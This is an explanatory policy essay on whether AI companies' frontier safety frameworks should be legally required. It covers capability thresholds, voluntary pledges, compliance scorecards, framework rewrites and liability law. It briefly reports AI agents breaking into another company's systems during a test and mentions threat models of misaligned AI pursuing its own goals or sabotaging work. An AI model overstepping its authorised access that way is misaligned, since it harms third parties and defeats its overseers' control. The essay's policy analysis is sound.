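# Voluntary or mandatory: should AI companies' frontier safety frameworks be required by law?

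## What is a frontier safety framework, and what would it mean to require one?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each have one, under various titles, and legislators have also used the terms "frontier AI framework" and "safety and security protocol". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's law defines it as a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

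Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since given them legal force, each in a different way, and the US Congress is considering bills that would go further. The American laws cover a few extreme harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and pledges in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that every US text covers the same core risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with little human control.

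Whether the law should require a framework depends a good deal on what is in one.

### From threshold to release decision

Most of a framework is procedure, which is easiest to understand by looking at how a company handles one danger. OpenAI's handling of biological weapons is a good example because the company publishes both its rules and many of its test scores.

OpenAI sets out its rules in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its voluntary policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, covers much of the same ground. It serves as the company's framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. When it published the regulatory document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the older policy as still the foundation of its approach. The two differ in places. For example, the voluntary policy concerns harms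 on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the regulatory one starts at roughly the thresholds in California's law.

The procedure begins with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs further safeguards. A safeguard, often called a "mitigation" in laws, is any measure that lowers a risk, such as blocking harmful answers or protecting the model from theft. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology. A model is "High" if it can give novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with the right tools and equipment, it can engineer or synthesize such a threat from start to finish without human intervention. The regulatory document uses the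 same wording for its Tiers 2 and 3.

OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the company cannot argue that its new model adds nothing because rival models already give the same help.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model within the policy's scope. For each evaluation, it sets a cutoff score in advance, and reaching it suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four such tests for the High level. One has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Astra scored 55.78%, above the cutoff of 31%, which is about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, below the cutoff of 54%, which came from a trial with 19 PhD scientists. A third test asks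 60 questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and seldom write down. Astra scored 63.33%, below the cutoff of 80%.

But Astra had refused to answer many of the tacit-knowledge questions, and a refusal reveals little about what a model knows. OpenAI therefore also computes an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer. Astra's upper bound was 90%, which is above the threshold. In all, three of the four tests came out above their thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High.

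OpenAI called this a precaution, and the evidence was mixed. Two of the three tests may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, so OpenAI is considering retiring them. It also acknowledges that laboratory studies with human participants might still change its conclusion. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the four separate tests for the Critical level.

The scores go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which makes what the policy calls a holistic judgment rather than relying on the scores alone. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

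For a High model, staff then write a second report, on safeguards. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch misusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Anthropic's latest models are an example of restricting access. According to the *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Anthropic offers one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public, with strict biology safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser ones.

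The advisory group now recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. With a major release, OpenAI publishes a system card (a "transparency report" in California's law) that summarises the tests and the company's reasoning. The company may remove or summarise passages in the published version to protect safety or intellectual property.

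No outsider has a veto at any point in this sequence. OpenAI brings in independent testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. Its policy forbids releasing a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company judges what is sufficient. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

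Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on what other companies do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two biology thresholds much like OpenAI's, and for each it lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry have defences that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past. For itself, it plans protections at least as strong as its present ones, extended to more kinds of use. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic, too, meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so a law that holds a company to "its framework" may not cover the better-known policy.

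### The voluntary beginnings

The White House obtained the first joint promises in July 2023, from seven companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse, and to publish a report with each significant new model. The reports were to include safety evaluations, but the companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that they could not responsibly disclose. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

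In a frontier safety framework, a company says in advance what it will do if a test of its model goes badly. OpenAI credits the idea to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic put the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect in September 2023. In early versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in a February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

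At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to continue developing a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, examines the clause on openness, in which signatories promised to explain publicly how they carried out the commitments, except where that would add to the danger or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to what society would gain. The clause also asks companies to show trusted actors, such as their home governments, what they keep from the public, where appropriate.

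Belfield stresses that the clause calls for weighing commercial sensitivity against public benefit, so sensitivity alone does not justify withholding information if the public has enough to gain. That is a fair reading of the text, but the company does the weighing itself, and the pledge does not provide for anyone to check the result.

The Paris deadline had an effect. As the summit opened in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its own. Peter Wildeford, writing from the summit in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, saw this as the usual early stage of safety regulation. He pointed out that airlines had adopted safety practices through their trade associations before aviation regulators built on them. Trying rules voluntarily first shows legislators which ones are workable.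 But he worried that a company can withdraw whenever it likes, and that competition gives it a reason to, since a firm that cuts corners gains an advantage over those that do not. He expected the pledges would need to become binding.

### Five meanings of "mandatory"

"Binding" can mean several things, and it helps to set them out as a ladder.

1. **No duty.** A company may publish a framework, rewrite it or do without one. Only general law, such as the law of negligence, applies.
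2. **A duty to publish.** The company must have a framework and show it to the public. What it puts in the framework is largely its own affair.
3. **A duty to follow what it published.** Breaking its own framework becomes a breach of the law.
4. **A duty to meet someone else's standard.** A legislature, regulator or standards body decides what counts as adequate testing or acceptable risk.
5. **An outside check, or government approval before release.** The company's own assessment no longer suffices.

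Suppose OpenAI released a High-capability model with no safeguards against biological misuse. With no legal duty, it would face criticism and, if harm followed, perhaps a lawsuit. A duty only to publish the framework would change little if OpenAI had already posted it on its website. A duty to follow the framework would make the release unlawful, unless OpenAI had first amended its text to allow the release. An external standard could make the release unlawful whatever OpenAI had written in its framework. Only an approval requirement would let someone outside the company stop the release before it happened.

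The table lists the main laws and proposals. The three state laws impose their most extensive duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law or proposal | Rung | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 3 | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 3 | Close to California's model after amendments in March 2026 |
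| Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026) | 3, with part of 5 | Adds a compulsory third-party audit |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 4, with part of 5 | The Act requires testing and risk reduction; the Code gives the detail and calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Pending federal bills | 5 | Would let the government block dangerous models |

A law can impose some requirements and leave other decisions to companies. In Illinois, an independent auditor checks whether a company follows the statute and its own framework, but the state does not prescribe how safe a model must be. In Europe, the Act binds every provider of the most powerful models, but signing the Code, which gives a detailed way to show compliance, is optional.

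The ladder also doesn't measure how many models a law covers. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and CSIS notes that they also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The ladder leaves out other duties too, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting critical safety incidents, a category that each state statute defines narrowly.

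People who agree on one requirement often disagree on the next, so "for or against regulation" describes the dispute badly. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but a year later he signed SB 53. Anthropic drafted its own disclosure scheme and recommended it to legislators. Legislators have been less willing to require outside evaluation. According to CSIS, New York's legislators dropped such a requirement in the face of fierce opposition, and California's added one in July 2025 but removed it before passage. In Europe, companies objected that the Code's clause on outside evaluators went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

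Positions also shift over time and with the level of government. In 2023, OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models, the top rung of the ladder. The Trump administration wants federal law to override state law, which is known as preemption, and wants the federal rules to be light. But in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the administration set up a voluntary outside check in which companies can give the government access to models before release.

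## Have companies kept the frameworks they wrote for themselves?

If companies reliably kept their voluntary promises, there would be less reason to make them law. Several groups have tried to find out whether companies do, usually by scoring each one against a pledge or checklist.

### The scorecards

The White House commitments of 2023 have been checked the most carefully. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined a year later. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws. A company got a point for a question if it had published enough evidence for a "yes" by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently,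 agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group averaged 44.6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple scored 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

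A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The method also errs in the companies' favour. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, and every company got its point for reporting what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway. The scores therefore can't be used to tell how much of this behaviour the pledge caused.

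Compliance with the Seoul commitments is simpler to test, because each signatory promised to publish a framework by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, released grades nine days after the deadline. Of the 16 original signatories, ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and six got an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that existed at the time against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study, carried out at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, assessed the text of each framework, not the company's conduct. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Six signatories, among them France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had still not published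 a framework.

Low scores are unsurprising when the frameworks are measured against industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%. Each of those provisions is already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that companies can do no better than the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues caution that firms far from the frontier may find it easy to promise things they will never have to do. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

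Their most important finding for compliance is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most relied on vague words such as "severe" or "acceptable". If a company does not define how much risk is acceptable, outsiders will rarely be able to show that it has broken its framework.

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, each free to weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence ran to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. No company got more than a C+ overall. On safety frameworks alone, the grades ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

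| What the scorecard measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | not graded |
| Wording of the framework, 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Safety practice overall, mid-2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Some of the graders also campaign on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute lobbies for tighter control of AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Another covers the company's part in shaping AI safety laws. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which advocates AI regulation. A company can therefore lose marks for its political positions, which have little to do with whether it kept its framework. SaferAI's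 scores are easier to check because it publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each one.

Even a neutral grader would have trouble judging compliance, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues admit that they may overrate companies that write well but do little, and underrate those that do a lot but write poorly. The scorecards are a fair guide to what companies disclose and promise, but the companies' own documents are better evidence of what happened to particular promises.

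### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that under the first version, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It changed its tests of autonomy without amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have understated the danger. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for as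 models grew. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, mainly to guard against people with modest expertise who might seek chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, it had built classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says it had to do that work because its policy made the safeguards a condition of launching new models. Although this is the company's own account, it is specific, and the classifiers it describes do exist.

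In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign government's control, from the threats it covered. A new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders generally, as well as state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet at about the time the company first had to meet it.

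Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went much further. The company had previously presented its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

Besides its argument about competitors, Anthropic gave reasons from experience. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but Washington had become less inclined to do so. Anthropic also said that some future safeguards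 might be beyond any single company, citing a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

The timing looks suspicious. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, though it conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic openly says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels because it doubted it could meet their requirements alone.

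The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. Stelling and colleagues quote the 2025 version of the policy, in which Anthropic says that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent ones. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy, but he granted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

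Anthropic has kept a narrower duty to delay. It applies if the company has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies. With several developers close together at the frontier, the condition may never be met.

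In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Once its models can automate AI research, an outside reviewer must see any report whose public version omits important information, and may publicly criticize the report. Readers will learn more about why Anthropic chose to proceed than they did under the old policy, but the new policy contains much less that would make it stop.

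### OpenAI and the clause about rivals

OpenAI has made one major revision to its policy, in April 2025. In the first version, the company called its list of dangers "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new ones. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable commitment in the revised text or in any other company's framework.

Critics of the revision objected most to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a less careful developer releases a model, provided OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than that developer. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company's refusal adds little safety and loses it customers. Stelling and colleagues report a similar argument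 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors take less care.

The clause is in tension with OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological capability. Under the clause, OpenAI can loosen the safeguards on its model after a rival's release, even though that release can't make the model count as less dangerous against the baseline.

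It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to keep risks below a company's own thresholds, because that promise did not depend on what rivals did. OpenAI could say that its loosened safeguards would still keep the risk below the threshold, but OpenAI itself would be making that judgment.

Critics fear a downward spiral, in which each company relaxes its safeguards because another has. OpenAI's wording gives some protection against this. If two companies both had its exact clause, each would have to stay more protective than the other, so they could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company with no such rule would set the minimum for everyone else, and OpenAI would decide how far above that minimum to stay.

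Other developers have looser versions. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed it to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that is only as dangerous as a rival's might not meet it. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote don't require either company to announce that a rival's conduct has changed its decision. OpenAI does have to announce this, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

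In early 2026, critics also accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

### Google DeepMind's edits and a late report

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025, in February and September. The September version added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending its coverage of misaligned models and of models it uses internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four main risk areas on their list.

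The same revision loosened the wording in several places. The February text set a threshold for AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress. In September this became "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without the number or the period. In February, Google DeepMind said that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated" as its understanding of threats changed. In September, it said that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". The February text named three internal councils that would review decisions, while the September text referred to an "appropriate governance function".

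Google DeepMind presented the new version of its framework as stronger, and it does cover a wider range of dangers. Stelling and colleagues found no justification for the looser passages. There may be good reasons for them, for example that a doubling of progress is hard to measure or that companies reorganise their committees, but readers have to guess.

The best-known complaint about Google DeepMind's conduct concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, then published a short model card about three weeks later and fuller test results at the end of April. It said that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

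The critics have a better case on timing under the White House pledge than under the Seoul one. The Seoul clause on openness set no deadline for reporting on a new model, while the White House pledge called for a report on each significant new model. A report that arrives weeks later arguably still satisfies the wording, but it comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model in the meantime, and calling the release experimental did not change who could use it.

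### xAI and Meta

xAI published only a draft framework for the Paris summit and released the final version in August 2025. In between, it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues note, its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. This is the clearest failure to follow a framework among the five leading American developers.

xAI's final framework was weaker than its draft. In the February draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August final version, it said only that it "may also provide" such experts with unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency to "we may notify", and dropped specific capability thresholds that its newest model, Grok 4, had already exceeded on hacking tests. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's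 reviewers had found neither a defined decision-maker in the framework nor a procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

Meta's record is more mixed. In February 2025, it was one of the ten companies that The Midas Project judged to have fallen short, although it had published a framework by then. It scored highest of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study for risk modelling, because it described concrete scenarios, such as a model carrying out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network without help. Meta has since expanded the framework, and its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from D to D+. Reviewers still thought the framework's treatment of chemical and biological weapons was inadequate, and noted that Meta did not disclose its thresholds or give its board power over releases. They added that Meta had backed away from earlier commitments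 to pause.

### Learning or retreat?

Companies that loosen their frameworks usually say they have learned something, while critics tend to say they are backing out. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and one of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

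Some revisions should be read differently. Companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, so a framework that never changed would probably be a bad one. Anthropic appears to have learned from experience when it lengthened its testing interval, since it identified a practical problem and changed the rule that had caused it. Some of its other revisions made the framework stricter. In March 2025 it added thresholds, and in April 2026 it gave its trust the power to demand an outside review.

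Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which defended its 2026 rewrite at length, with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened passages without saying why. They argue that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from backsliding unless companies log their changes and give reasons. Explanations do help, but a change can still be a retreat even when the company explains it fully and honestly.

The timing of a revision is better evidence, because changing a rule just as it takes effect suggests that the company did not want to follow it. By that test xAI looks worst, and Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 does not look good either. But a company often discovers that a threshold is badly drawn only when a model gets close to it. In 2023, for example, Anthropic could not have known how inconclusive its biology tests would be.

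Anthropic's 2026 rewrite made one change because of experience and another because of a forecast. Anthropic had found in practice that its tests were ambiguous, and it learned from this by asking for overall arguments about safety in place of fixed levels. It dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not because it predicted that less careful rivals would pull ahead, though it acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". The prediction may well be correct, but Anthropic gave up the promise before anything had tested it, so critics are right to call that change a retreat.

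A developer may delete a promise from its framework but continue the practice, in which case the deletion matters less than it seems. An outside auditor with access to the company could check. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether it followed its main procedures. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have published frameworks, but outsiders have no comparable way to check what most of those five do in practice.

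### What companies did without compulsion

Companies have done much that no law required. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since built classifiers, like the ones it developed for ASL-3, to guard against biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute test their models, and Wang and colleagues found no comparable arrangement at the other 14 companies they studied. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who are generally critical, praised the breadth of OpenAI's risk assessments and its use of outside testers.

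Some companies have also held models back. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, to allow more time for safety tests. It could not have recalled the model once people had copies. OpenAI released the model the following month.

Anthropic's restraint with Mythos in 2026 was more striking. The model could find software flaws and write working attacks on them, some for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and waited until June to release a related model, Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. Even so, within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security.

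Anthropic appears to have held Mythos back on its own judgement, not because its framework required it. The four thresholds in the July 2026 version of its policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research. None covers hacking, so they would not have stopped a less cautious management from releasing the model.

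## Can existing law already hold a company to a voluntary framework?

Opponents of new AI statutes often argue that older laws can already be used to punish a company that lies about its safety measures or takes careless risks. Older laws can apply to new technology. Wildeford cites a political consultant who used AI to clone President Biden's voice for calls discouraging people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls. Wildeford also warns that badly designed statutes do harm, citing a federal environmental law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and delay even clean energy projects.

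But the older laws were not written for safety frameworks, so a plaintiff has to argue that a company that broke its framework is liable under one of them. The main candidates are laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, securities law, negligence and public nuisance.

### Deceptive and unfair practices

A plaintiff can treat a framework as a statement to customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

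Online privacy is the closest precedent. From the late 1990s, many websites published privacy policies that no general federal law required, and the FTC treated breaking them as deception. Facebook settled one such case in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

A safety framework is harder to enforce in this way. A privacy policy plainly bears on whether to use a website because it concerns the customer's own data, but a framework mainly protects strangers, so a court would want some evidence that customers cared about it. The company must also have misled people, for instance by making a promise it did not intend to keep or by still advertising a practice it had stopped. Breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive. A company that openly amends its framework before it changes course has arguably misled nobody, which would make it hard to sue Anthropic for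 dropping its promise to pause.

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. It bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. "Fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff sue over violations of almost any other law. LawAI, a legal think tank, thinks California would probably use it to enforce the state's training-data disclosure statute, which has no enforcement clause. "Unfair" can cover a practice that does more harm than good even if the company promised nothing, though California's courts have not settled on one test for it.

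The law also covers more than ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a suit proceed over Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. A company does something similar when it publishes a framework describing how it tests and guards its models.

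California's attorney general can sue under this law without showing that anyone lost money, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. In 2022, an appeals court upheld penalties totaling $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can win an injunction or restitution but not damages. Few of the people a framework is meant to protect could show such a loss before a disaster.

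### Statements to investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 exposed it to suits by many shareholders over its statements about safety. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about an important fact, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The rule also covers sales of private shares, but when a company is listed, courts usually presume that its public statements affected the market price. Investors who bought shares in the offering don't have to show that the company knew of an error if it was in the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

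Securities law can apply to safety claims that no regulator required a company to make. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the mining company Vale for misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports. One of those dams, in Brazil, had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale settled the following year for $55.9 million.

Courts are less receptive to lawsuits over statements that only describe a company's ideals. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke an ethics code that he had publicly championed. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it read the code as aspirational, not as a claim that everyone was obeying it. Much of a safety framework could fail for the same reason. Anthropic's current statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" contains almost nothing that an investor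 could prove false. It is much easier to check a statement that the company has tested a model in a certain way or has a certain safeguard running.

Judgements about safety fall in between. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Suppose a company told investors that it considered its safeguards adequate but did not mention that its own security team had concluded the opposite. Investors could have a case even if the company's executives believed what they wrote.

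In its amended registration statement of 10 November, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to underwrite. Four nonprofits that are suing the company cite the passage in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A warning like this protects a company because investors can't easily claim later that they weren't told about the risk. The protection weakens if the company presents a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred. A federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on that ground in 2023, over its warnings that outsiders might misuse user data.

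The bigger problem is that securities law compensates only investors, and only for money they lost on their shares. If a company broke its framework to release a dangerous model and its share price rose, its shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

### Negligence

Negligence law protects a wider group of people, and it applies even if the company promised nothing. The injured person must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. According to Wildeford's summary, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, says an AI developer might be liable if it develops AI carelessly, such as by letting loose a computer worm, if its AI system pursues goals in harmful ways, or if it fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

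Courts have started to hear such claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that her son died by suicide because of his conversations with a chatbot. As the National Law Review reports, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss all of her claims, which included negligence and deceptive trade practices. The judge let the case continue without deciding whether the company had been careless.

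Frameworks matter in negligence cases because judges and juries often decide what is reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that a voluntary safety practice can become an industry custom, which plaintiffs can use against a company that ignores it. For example, several leading developers now run classifiers to block help with biological weapons. If another company released an equally capable model without such classifiers and someone used it in an attack, the victims could cite its competitors' use of them as evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care.

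Following industry custom doesn't always protect a company from liability, however. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a 1928 storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried one, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. AI companies therefore can't defend themselves merely by showing that their rivals are equally lax.

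Courts are less certain to admit a company's own framework as evidence. California's courts have allowed juries to consider an organisation's internal safety rules, though breaking a rule does not by itself prove negligence. Virginia's courts have generally excluded such rules, partly so that a company is not penalised for holding itself to a higher standard than the law does. Even where a court admits the framework, a jury will learn little from terms for acceptable risk as vague as those Stelling and colleagues found.

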